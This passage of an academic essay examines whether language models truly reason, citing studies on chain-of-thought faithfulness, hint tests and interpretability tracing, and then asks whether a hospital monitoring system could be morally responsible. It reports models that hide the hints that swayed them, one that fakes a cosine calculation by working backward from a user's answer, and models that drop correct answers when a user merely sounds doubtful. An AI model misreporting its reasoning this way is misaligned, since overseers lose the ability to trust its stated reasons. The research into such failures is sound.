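Models may be much better at rejecting a falsehood when they are shown evidence against it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models a wrong hint together with passages that either settled the question or left it open. Several models adopted the hint when the passages left the question open. When the passages settled it, accuracy rose by about 93 percentage points, and only one response in the whole study still gave the hinted answer. The main comparison used 18 questions, but the effect is too large to be due to chance.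 These models probably followed the evidence much more readily than Zhang and Li's agents because a hint is much easier to give up than a fact learned in training.

When the evidence isn't decisive, a model may judge a document by how it looks. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that, in tests of 20 models, false medical claims fooled them more often in realistic discharge notes than in social media conversations. (Mount Sinai, which led the research, gives the number of models as nine in *Can Medical AI Lie?*) A doctor's note does deserve more trust than a stranger's post, but it could wrongly say that Mrs Hale's resting pulse is normally 240. A monitor that accepted this because of the letterhead could reason correctly from it and still ignore the reading that should have saved her.

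## Checking whether the stated reasoning produces the conclusion

Suppose the hospital's language model writes in its note, "Pulse 135, lactate high, so internal bleeding is likely," and the monitor calls a doctor. The argument is reasonable, but the model may have selected the call before it wrote anything, perhaps because the file came from intensive care, where most patients need a doctor. Tests of modus ponens, revision and bad data can miss this because they mostly compare a system's answers with the evidence, and a system can reach the right answer without using the argument it prints.

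Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated chain of thought reports what led to the answer. A chain of thought can accurately describe what happened inside the model without helping to cause the answer, just as a recipe on the kitchen wall can describe exactly what a cook does even if she never looks at it. A model could also rely on every step it wrote and still leave out the factor that decided the answer.

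### Editing the chain of thought

The simplest way to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer is to change the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a model of 175 billion weights in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one problem, 30 per cent of Huhulians own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2 per cent of all Huhulians have at least four. When they inserted a mistaken step that used 20 per cent instead of 24, the model continued from it and got 6 per cent. That was not among the choices, so the model picked 4.67.

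The model plainly used the text there, but how often depended on the task. The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, and less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. Relying on the text did not always make the model much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, writing out the steps raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 per cent, yet the answers depended on the text more than they did in any other set except the algebra problems.

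Lanham and colleagues also replaced the written reasoning with rows of dots. The dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of writing out the reasoning did not come merely from extra computing time. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the model was not storing information in its choice of words.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar test on three much smaller models. It goes like this:

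1. Take a question that the model answers correctly, with at least three written steps.
2. Corrupt one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7 or by asserting that a wrong choice is clearly right.
3. Delete everything after that step.
4. Make the model continue from there, and see whether its answer is now wrong.

The model has to continue from the corrupted text because, if asked for the answer in a new turn, it could solve the problem again. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, the error carried through to the answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 per cent on general exam questions and 40.9 per cent on hard reasoning problems. The mathematics had altered numbers while the other sets had false claims in words, so the type of error could have explained the difference. Jia and Mu therefore also put false claims into the school mathematics, where 6.5 per cent carried through, and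 altered numbers in harder arithmetic, where 64.5 per cent did. The rate depended on how hard the task was for the model. A small model with reasoning training let fewer errors through.

On easy problems, then, the model's answer often doesn't depend on its written steps, though the model may still have reasoned. A model that gets the right answer despite an error in those steps may have ignored the error, or may have noticed it and corrected for it. Jia and Mu had another language model sort such cases into these two kinds. The share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent depending on its instructions, and only the count of wrong answers was stable.

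When a model follows a corrupted step, the result is also ambiguous. If it multiplies by 7 because the previous line contains a 7, it is using its premises as a reasoner should, but if it switches its answer because someone inserted "the answer is clearly B", it may only be responding to the confident wording.

Another approach is to check when the model settles on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the final answer from the activations of two large reasoning models while they were still writing. They also forced the models to answer early. On easy recall questions, the probes could read the answer long before it was clear from the text. Stopping at that point saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens at similar accuracy, so most of the remaining text was not needed to reach the answer. On difficult science questions, the saving was at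 most 30 per cent. The models backtracked almost only in responses where the probes had found a large shift in the favoured answer. A "wait" in the middle of a chain of thought is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain.

### Planting a hint

Editing the chain of thought can show that it influences the answer, but not whether it leaves out other influences. To test for omissions, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours C or an answer placed in the file's metadata. They keep the cases where the hint changed the model's answer and count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint.

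The best-known study of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it in only 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that omitted the hints were longer than those that mentioned them, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

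Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a much later model than R1. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did. Because the rates vary so much, a hospital can't apply one model's figure to another.

A keyword count also found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking text but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are summaries and leave things out. Either way, a doctor who reads only the note would miss most of the acknowledgements. The rates are rough, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points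 apart.

A report that leaves something out is incomplete, but the steps it includes may still have helped produce the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises this objection to the hint test. It takes the cases that the test counts as unfaithful, replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the text was helping to produce the answer, even though it never mentioned the hint. Perhaps the hint drew the model's attention to C, and the written argument for C then led it to choose that answer. Similarly, a doctor who justifies her diagnosis by the symptoms may not mention the colleague whose chance remark made her think of it.

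Whether a model acknowledges a hint can also depend on the kind of hint. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. A test that used only harmful hints would have suggested that the model almost always acknowledges hints.

Models can give misleading reasons without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests for this by asking pairs of questions that can't both be answered yes. An engineer could ask the monitor's language model whether the patient in bed 4 is in more danger than the one in bed 7, and in a separate conversation ask whether the reverse is true. If the model says yes both times and supports each answer with a different plausible argument, something other than those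 arguments is probably producing the answers. Reasoning models did better than others in that study but were still not entirely faithful.

### Tracing and altering the steps inside

Neither kind of test reveals what the model did instead of following its text, so researchers have to examine its internal workings to find out. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data.

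The researchers first built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", which are units that often stand for something a person can name, such as Texas. They then traced which features activated which others. The resulting graph contained both steps. Because the copy was imperfect, they treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it on the real model:

- When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened, and the model named other state capitals.
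- When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that weren't capitals.
- When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

"Sacramento" is hard to explain as a memorised ending to a sentence about Dallas. The intermediate representation evidently helped determine the answer through its content, as the causal account of inference requires. But the graph also contained direct links from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route, and it may not be possible to classify a single answer as simply reasoned or remembered.

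The Dallas case combines facts that the model had stored in training. Modus ponens has to work on newly supplied premises, so it needs a separate test. An engineer could give a model three sentences: if Mrs Hale's wristband is red, she is allergic to penicillin; if it is blue, she is allergic to latex; it is red. In the third sentence only, she would then replace the model's state for "red" with its state for "blue" and see whether the answer changes from penicillin to latex. As a control, she would make the same replacement with both conditionals removed. If the model still answered "latex", it would not be getting the answer from the conditional.

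#### A calculation that ran backwards

Tracing can also expose a false chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, in a prompt where the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave 0.8 as the cosine, as though it had calculated it, but the graph indicated that it had worked backward from the user's 4. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the supposed cosine changed to fit. When the problem instead needed the square root of 64, which the model could find, it wrote 8 regardless of what the user suggested.

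Tracing is valuable because the written steps might look equally sound in both cases, but it is laborious and does not always work. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that tracing takes a few hours even for a prompt of tens of words, and modern chains of thought run to thousands. The method also captures only part of the computation. When the model had no hint to work from and claimed to have calculated a cosine, the researchers found no sign of a calculation, but they could not rule out one that their tools had missed.

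A state that predicts what a model will do may only accompany the cause, so altering states matters as much as reading them. Jia and Mu used a probe on Gemma's activations to predict quite well whether the model would follow a corrupted step. But pushing the activations along one direction the probe had found did not flip the behaviour. Using eight directions together flipped about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error.

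*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses such alterations to test how a model's written reasoning relates to its answer. It identifies the features the two share and measures how much they affect the model's probabilities. On average, the shared features had 88 per cent of the effect of all the features that mattered for the answer, and other sets of features had much less. So the reasoning and the answer drew largely on the same features. But these features mattered about as much when the model answered directly, so the model could use them without writing out any reasoning. The text may agree with the answer because both come from the same features.

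### Reasoning or the appearance of it

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, think that language models only appear to reason abductively. Abduction is inferring a possible explanation from an observation, as when you come home to a wet lawn and suppose that it rained. Its form is "if A then B; B; so, tentatively, A". This would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent if it were meant as a deduction, but doctors use it to make guesses that later evidence can overturn, such as suspecting bleeding from a fast pulse. Inference to the best explanation adds a comparison between rival guesses.

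In an example from Floridi and colleagues, a user says that Alice found Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor next to a spilt cup of coffee. The model suggests that he slipped on the coffee and hit his head, adds that he may have fainted, and judges slipping more plausible. According to Floridi and colleagues, the model's training text is full of people who slip on spills and writers who list possible causes and then choose one, and the model reproduces these patterns without weighing the explanations. They argue that it doesn't understand what the words refer to, can't check whether its explanation is true, and isn't aware of its own ignorance, so it offers an explanation even when it should say that it doesn't know. If a model outperforms people on a puzzle, it may have seen many like it, and a small change to the format may make it fail.

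They expect the reply that reasoning models are different, and answer that these models still predict tokens, including the hidden reasoning they write on a scratchpad. If a future model needed a special component for abduction, that would only confirm that present models lack it.

The answer about reasoning models is the weakest part of the case. These models do predict tokens, but that describes the task, not how the model does it. Millière and Buckner call confusing the two the redescription fallacy. In the Dallas experiment, the model used an intermediate state about Texas to choose its next token. It had learned the association between Texas and Austin from text, as Floridi and colleagues would expect, but it then combined that association with another one. The model used learned associations to carry out an inference, so the two are compatible here.

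The claim about ignorance also needs qualifying. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer by default, and that features for familiar names suppressed this default. It answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, it claimed that Batkin played chess. Anthropic attributes some invented answers to the same mechanism misfiring without intervention, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. So the model does have a mechanism that tracks what information it has, though unreliably.

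Two other findings favour Floridi and colleagues because they show models failing to check their conclusions. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra badly overestimated how many geometry conjectures it could solve, and many research agents kept a familiar answer when the data contradicted it. Yet reasoning models also updated almost perfectly on invented proteins, which they could not have done by repeating familiar explanations. Floridi and colleagues' illustrative story about Bob could be turned into a similar test by adding that Bob is diabetic, that his blood sugar was very low, and that the spill was nowhere near his feet. A model that only repeats the familiar story would still say he slipped.

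Part of their view, like Searle's, can't be tested this way. Swapping a model's internal features could not show that its words get their meaning from contact with the world, or that it consciously understands them.

#### Imitation that does the work

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, agree that language models lack understanding, but deny that reasoning always needs it. They think reasoning models have undermined the older view that a reasoner must grasp symbols and the relations between them. Engineers train such a model first on worked solutions and then by rewarding it for good ones. The model learns to imitate a person thinking aloud, and this imitation solves problems because the model, unlike a parrot, can build on what it has already produced and correct its own mistakes. Kempt and Lavie add that children pick up many ways of reasoning by copying others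 before they understand why these work, and that adults often use rules of thumb they couldn't justify.

They concede that this sort of reasoning is brittle, because superficial similarities between cases can mislead a model that lacks common sense. They also see little reason to believe that the chain of thought puts an underlying process of symbolic reasoning into words, and they think that writing the steps can itself be the reasoning.

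If so, their argument depends on whether the written steps affect the answer, and the experiments with edited text suggest that this varies. The description fits well on a hard problem, where a corrupted line changes the answer. Kempt and Lavie cite a mathematical reason for this, a proof that models of the current type can solve more kinds of problem with intermediate text than in a single step. On an easy question, the model has its answer before the text reveals it, so the imitation continues after the problem is solved. Kempt and Lavie also mention tasks on which meaningless filler, unlike the dots that Lanham and colleagues tried, did as well as a written chain of thought. In those tasks the extra tokens helped regardless of their content.

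Their definition of reasoning is also looser than step 1. They allow reasoning to be "purely behavioral", meaning the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. A program that looked up finished arguments in an enormous table might behave the same way, and only the words "one's own intellectual capacity" would exclude it. Step 1 excludes it more clearly by requiring that the system's states cause its conclusions through inference rules.

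### When people misreport their reasons

People give false accounts of their own thinking as well. Psychologists call this confabulation when the speaker is sincere. In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident, making it sway. Many then found the solution within a minute, but most of them did not mention the swaying cord when he asked how they had thought of it. One, a psychology professor, said he had imagined monkeys swinging through trees.

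In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson discuss this experiment and one of their own, in which they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave the pair's position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

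The professor and the shoppers were equally wrong about what had influenced them, but the professor had solved a problem. He saw that a swinging cord would come within reach, and was mistaken only about where the idea had come from. The shoppers had no good reason for their choice. A false report therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning was good, and one has to examine the underlying process to find out.

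Language models can also reason in one way and describe another. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. In fact, one path inside the model had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Claude had added the numbers, but not by the method it described. In the case of the false cosine, the model also reasoned differently from how it claimed. It assumed that the answer was 4 and, because the answer was five times the cosine, validly inferred that the cosine must be 0.8. It had no good reason to rely on that assumption, and it presented the inference as a calculation.

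Maier's professor gave his explanation afterwards, so it could not have helped him with the cords, and the same is true of Claude's account of its addition. But a chain of thought comes before the answer, so even a false one can change what the model does next. If the monitor's language model invents a symptom to justify calling a doctor, it may go on to recommend treatment for that symptom.

How much an unfaithful report counts against a system depends on the standard of reasoning. Step 1 requires no report. Pettit's standard is more demanding because he thinks a reasoner uses sentences to consider what follows from what. If an engineer could reverse every "so" in the monitor's note without changing the call, the note would not be reasoning in his sense, even if the network behind it had weighed the readings well.

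## Judging whether such reasoning meets the conditions of moral responsibility

Suppose the hospital's monitor passes every test described so far. It draws inferences, revises them and rejects bad data for good reasons, and experiments that alter its internal states confirm that it reaches its decisions this way. Step 4 of the five-step argument implies that the monitor can therefore be morally responsible. Whether it can depends on what responsibility requires and how much of that the three capacities provide.

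### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually give two conditions for moral responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The person must have had enough control over what she did (the control condition) and been sufficiently aware of what she was doing (the knowledge condition, also called the epistemic condition). A nurse who injects too much of a drug because someone knocks her arm lacks control, and one who gives the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle lacks knowledge. Neither deserves blame if she was reasonably careful.

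"Knowledge" is a slightly misleading name for this condition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, philosophers tend to write about awareness or true belief instead. One reason is that a person who believes an act is wrong and does it anyway can hardly excuse herself by saying she didn't strictly know it was wrong.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller list four things an agent must be aware of to be morally responsible: the action, whether it is right or wrong, its consequences, and the alternatives. She must be aware of the action under a description that makes it intentional. If Brian pulls a trigger but knows only that he is bending his index finger, he does not pull the trigger intentionally. She need only foresee the consequences a reasonable person would, in general terms, such as that somebody may get hurt. To be responsible for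 a wrong action, she must also be aware of at least one permissible alternative.

People seldom think about all this while they act. A driver may get home safely while thinking about something else, but we would still hold her responsible if her inattention injured someone. The philosopher Neil Levy therefore requires only that the information be "personally available", meaning that the agent could easily retrieve it for use in reasoning and that it is helping to guide what she does. The driver's information about pedestrians meets both requirements.

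The second requirement is easy to overlook in a machine. The monitor might store the rule that a nurse should check doubtful readings and recite it whenever an engineer asked, but if the rule had no influence on the monitor's calls, it would not be available in Levy's sense. This can happen, as shown by the language model that used one internal state to report a passage's language and another to continue the passage.

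### Responding to reasons

Some philosophers think that control requires a kind of free will that is incompatible with determinism. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller know of nobody who has claimed that machines have this kind of free will, so they rely on an account of control that does not require it. On the most popular such account, control is reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an action and to act accordingly.

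John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this account in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They consider how the mechanism that produced an action, such as ordinary deliberation, would have responded to different reasons. Receptivity is the mechanism's ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity is its ability to produce action in line with them.

If responsibility required the mechanism to recognise and act on every sufficient reason, nobody would be responsible for failing to do what she knew she should. But it isn't enough for the mechanism to respond in a single possible situation. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who meets this weak standard because in some possible situation he would have recognised a reason not to steal and held back. Intuitively, that does not make him responsible. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange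 patterns. A monitor that responded to signs of danger only when the patient's surname began with Q would also meet the weak standard, but we would not say that it recognised danger.

Their solution is to require more receptivity than reactivity. The mechanism must recognise reasons regularly, in a pattern that makes sense, but it need act on a sufficient reason in only one possible situation. This allows for weakness of will. A nurse who sees that she should check on a patient but stays in her chair is to blame partly because she saw that she should go. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) reports Alfred Mele's objection that such weak reactivity is inadequate. To see why one might agree with him, suppose a patient monitor's alarm has jammed so that only a cardiac arrest can set it off. The monitor recognises every other emergency but can't respond to any of them, yet it meets the reactivity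 requirement because it reacts to a sufficient reason in one situation.

An engineer should therefore test receptivity and reactivity separately, each over a range of cases. She can vary the reasons for calling a doctor, check whether the monitor's assessment changes, and then check whether its calls change too. The monitor doesn't have to deliberate. A person who jumps into the water to save a drowning child may not think about it first, but she is still responding to a reason. (Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, as *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza’s View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* explains, which is a harder matter when somebody else designed it.)

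### What the three capacities supply

Inference helps a system foresee consequences. If the monitor accepts that Mrs Hale's heart may be racing, and that a racing heart can kill if nobody comes, it can infer that she may die if it stays silent. Revision lets it take account of a reason that appears late, or drop one that no longer holds. Rejecting bad data keeps it from responding to a false alarm caused by a loose wire. A system with none of these capacities could hardly meet either condition.

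But all three capacities concern what is true and what will happen. The monitor's makers could train the same kind of network to watch over a warehouse of bananas, where "danger" means that the fruit may spoil. It could infer, revise and reject bad readings as well as the monitor on the ward. Nothing in step 1 requires either system to recognise that a patient's death matters more than a spoiled banana. A machine could also use all three capacities to work out how to kill Mrs Hale without anyone noticing.

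Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think a machine could acquire the missing moral recognition without much difficulty. They argue that detecting a morally relevant fact doesn't take a special moral sense. We recognise that somebody is drowning by the shouting and waving, just as we recognise apples by their colours and shapes, and a machine can detect the shouting and waving too. To represent right and wrong, they say, the machine needs only a function that assigns a verdict such as "permissible" or "wrong" to each action in its circumstances, and feedback can adjust this function.

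That may be enough for labelling actions, but the labels might not affect what the system does. The monitor might also have only memorised its examples, and so mislabel new cases. To recognise moral reasons regularly, it would have to respond to the features that make an act wrong, including in situations its makers never labelled.

In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer describe what this kind of recognition might involve. They borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between habits, which repeat the same performance, and skills, which adapt to new circumstances. An old rule-based chess program will keep losing to the same strategy. A program that learns by reinforcement, adjusting its play to rewards and penalties, can improve, but it may be maximising its reward without understanding why one strategy is better. A skilled person comes to see certain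 features of a situation as reasons, so she can explain what she did and learn from correction what she should have taken into account.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether learning systems can do this, though they suspect the difference is one of degree. A system that could do it would be responsible for its performance in the way a chess player is responsible for her game. They think moral responsibility also requires sensitivity to moral reasons.

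Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, thinks a moral agent must also be able to evaluate its own beliefs and desires and decide whether they are good reasons for acting. It must follow moral rules because it endorses them, so a machine with good behaviour wired into it would deserve no praise. If he is right, step 4 is false, because a system could satisfy step 1 with only first-order states. The woman who rescues the child without thinking is not a counterexample, because she can evaluate her reasons even if she doesn't do so at the time. Podschwadek adds that an agent able to endorse moral rules could also find them incoherent and decide to break them. For that reason, a hospital might well prefer a monitor that lacks this ability.

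### A true reading that the monitor discards

One night the electrode shows Mrs Hale's pulse as 240, while the sensor on her finger still reads 80. The 240 is correct because her heart has gone into a dangerous rhythm. The finger sensor is wrong because her hands are cold. On the invented figures used earlier, the chance of such a rhythm is about 9 per cent when the finger sensor doesn't confirm a reading of 240. The monitor concludes that the electrode is loose, discards the reading and calls nobody, and by morning Mrs Hale has permanent brain damage.

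The monitor reasoned well about the electrode, since a fault was about ten times as likely as the rhythm. Its mistake was to do nothing about the remaining 9 per cent. Suppose its makers had set it to call only when the chance of an emergency reached 10 per cent. This threshold implies a view of how bad a missed emergency is compared with a needless call. If p is the probability of the rhythm, it is better to call whenever

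p × (harm of a missed rhythm) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless call)

Setting the threshold at p = 0.1 means treating leaving a woman in a deadly rhythm as only nine times as bad as sending a nurse to her bed for nothing, because the two sides are equal at that ratio. If it were a thousand times as bad, the monitor should call when p reaches about 0.001. This comparison is the moral part of the decision. The monitor's makers settled it, perhaps without noticing, and no evidence the monitor receives can change it.

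| Condition | Does the monitor meet it? | What if it could explain and withdraw its judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising factual reasons | Mostly: it would have accepted the 240 if the finger sensor had agreed | It could also take account of a nurse's remark that the patient's hands are cold |
| Recognising moral reasons | There is no sign of it, because a fixed threshold does the weighing | It might, if an argument about the harm changed its later decisions |
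| Acting on reasons | Yes, within the range its threshold allows | It could also reverse a decision when someone challenged it |
| Awareness of consequences | Only if it represents what its silence may lead to, and not just a danger score | An explanation that mentions the harm is evidence, if tests show that this influenced the decision |
| Awareness of alternatives | It can call or stay silent, but may not represent either as an option | It could mention options, such as having someone check the electrode |
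| Awareness that silence is wrong | No | Only if it recognises moral reasons |
| Awareness of the action as its own | Unclear | Writing "I discarded the reading" would not settle it |

Suppose the monitor can explain its judgement, and writes that it discarded a reading of 240 because the finger sensor read 80. A nurse replies that Mrs Hale's hands are cold, and the monitor withdraws the judgement and calls a doctor. This might save her, and it shows that the monitor responds to reasons about the sensor. A human who saw only the two numbers would also be excused for not knowing about the cold hands, but not for ignoring a 9 per cent chance of a deadly rhythm.

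To test whether the monitor responds to moral reasons, the nurse could tell it that it should have called anyway, because a wasted walk matters very little compared with a life. If it recognised this as a reason, it should become more cautious about other dangers, such as a doubtful potassium result, but not about trivial ones. If it changes just as much when the nurse merely insists that it was wrong, it may only be giving way to her. Even if it passed, correcting itself afterwards would not make it responsible for that night, because responsibility depends on what it could do at the time, and a later correction is only evidence of that.

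### Awareness of an action as one's own

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller make one of the best cases that a machine could be responsible. They think it could in principle meet the control condition, because machines can detect morally relevant facts and respond to them. They also think it could meet most of the knowledge condition. They define belief by its function, so they see no reason a machine could not have beliefs. Machines can represent consequences and alternatives, and in some fields, such as share trading, they predict consequences better than people do. When such representations guide a machine's behaviour, the information in them is available in Levy's sense.

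Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller leave open one condition, awareness of an action as one's own. In their example, Marta believes that people with COVID-19 should stay at home. She takes a substance that changes the colour of an infected person's nose and checks the mirror, but a sudden change in the light hides the new colour, so she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." Marta hears and believes this, but doesn't realise that she is the Marta in question. She knows what Marta is doing, that it is wrong, and what might follow. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller hold that she is still not responsible, because she could not say "*I* am going to the cinema with COVID-19".

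Philosophers call the missing information *de se*, or first-personal. Adapting an argument by David Lewis, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller imagine the *Star Wars* robots C3PO and R2D2 in a room, where C3PO is naming events aloud and R2D2 is beeping. Each knows every fact about the room that one could state without "I" or "here", including which robot is beeping. It doesn't follow that either knows which robot it is.

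The monitor could be in Marta's position. Suppose there are twelve identical monitors on the ward, and a shared log records that monitor 7 is failing to respond to a dangerous rhythm. Monitor 7 could read this and infer that monitor 7 ought to call a doctor, yet not call one. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller deny that first-person awareness consists in having a name or tag for oneself, so on their view storing the name "monitor 7" in its memory would not be enough. An engineer could also program monitor 7 to reconsider its decisions whenever it receives a report about monitor 7. The report would then have much the same practical effect as the thought "that's me" has on a person.

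Whether this would count as first-person awareness depends on which theory of such awareness is right. Some philosophers explain it by conscious experience, in which case we can't yet tell whether a machine could have it. Sebastián's theory connects it with self-maintenance, the way living things preserve the conditions for their survival. He and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine could not do the same. Other philosophers deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation. If they are right, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller say, our reluctance to hold machines responsible is probably unjustified.

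Their argument is more convincing about first-person awareness than about moral understanding. They consider the objection that machines don't grasp what makes wrong actions wrong, and so cannot express moral meaning through their actions. They reply that this notion of moral meaning rests on an analogy with conversation, and that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already converse intelligibly. But a model can discuss cruelty intelligibly even if the suffering of others doesn't count as a reason in its decisions. They also claim only that such a machine is possible, which would not show that the monitor on the ward is responsible.

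### The comparison with corporations

Another argument starts from companies, which many people already hold responsible even though they are not human beings. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap. One way to close it is to hold the company itself responsible. He expects similar gaps where machines make important decisions, because a machine may do harm even if everyone who built and used it was careful.

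List argues that an entity can be morally responsible only if it can make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them, has reasonable access to the information these judgements require, and controls its choice between options. List does not hold machines responsible merely because nobody else is, since a hurricane can also do enormous damage for which nobody is to blame, and it isn't responsible either.

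Some companies seem to meet the conditions of moral responsibility. They have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can challenge their actions by giving them moral reasons. List calls such companies "conversable", a term he borrows from Pettit. List regards a company as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics, so he sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not meet the conditions too.

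Unlike a machine, a company consists of people who already understand moral reasons. Perhaps it can respond to a complaint only because somebody in the complaints office can. List answers that it matters only whether the company as a whole responds, not how, and that a machine could respond in some other way. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that only a human individual can be responsible. But every company we know of relies on human judgement at some point, so companies do not show that anything could respond to moral reasons without it.

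List thought in 2021 that existing systems did not yet qualify. Language models have since become fluent at discussing moral reasons, so people who argue with them may think they respond to reasons. But some also abandon correct answers when a user merely sounds doubtful, and a system that does this with every user is not responding to reasons.

List also proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible, or if somebody else takes on full responsibility for it. A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, argues against this rule on the grounds that a medical system might make far fewer errors than doctors without being a moral agent. Banning it would lead to more deaths, and regulators could monitor its performance and withdraw it if it became unsafe.

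The reply also objects to transferring responsibility. The gap arises because nobody is fully responsible for the harm, so it would be unfair to hold one person fully responsible. A company's members make up the company, and some of them have agreed to answer for it, but nobody has that relation to a machine. No-fault insurance could compensate patients without blaming anyone. These are good reasons to doubt the rule, and they would apply to the monitor as it stands, but they do not count against List's claim that a machine could in principle be responsible. On that question the reply says, more tentatively, that moral AI is still highly theoretical and may prove technically infeasible, and that it may prove impossible for the machine itself to be responsible. Unless the machine counts as a person, its developer would most likely hold any money set aside for compensation, which is ordinary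 corporate responsibility. Who pays for the harm, however, is a separate question from who deserves blame for it.

### An agent that learns reasons from correction

In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), Baum, Dargasz and colleagues propose a design for a machine that acts on explicit moral reasons. Their example is a simulated robot that must carry a parcel across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless someone pulls them out. If the robot moves onto an occupied square of the bridge, it pushes the person there into the water.

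Ordinary reinforcement learning would teach the robot to deliver quickly. Baum and colleagues add a set of default rules, which hold unless a stronger rule overrides them. One is "if someone is drowning, rescue them", and another is "if someone is on the bridge, wait". The robot works as follows:

1. It receives a list of the morally relevant facts, such as that someone is drowning.
2. It finds the rules that these facts trigger and checks whether any single move fits them all.
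3. If none does, a higher-ranking rule defeats a lower one. If neither ranks higher, the robot picks one at random.
4. A filter called a moral shield blocks every move that conflicts with the chosen rule. The robot then uses its ordinary training to select among the moves that remain.
5. If it acts wrongly, a "moral judge", who may be a person or a program, names what it should have done and the reason. The robot adds this as a rule if it is new, and ranks it above the rules it acted on.

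Suppose one person is drowning and another is on the bridge, blocking the robot's way. The robot has a rule to rescue and a rule to wait, but no ranking between them, and it happens to choose waiting. The judge tells it that it should have rescued the person because that person was drowning. From then on, it ranks rescuing above waiting and attempts the rescue whenever the two rules conflict.

The design keeps moral reasons separate from the reward for delivering parcels, so nobody has to decide how many minutes of delay a life is worth. The hospital monitor's threshold, by contrast, implicitly assigns a weight to a missed emergency. The robot's rules also explain its choices, because they determine which moves it can make. Correcting the robot changes both the verdict in the current case and which reason prevails in later ones.

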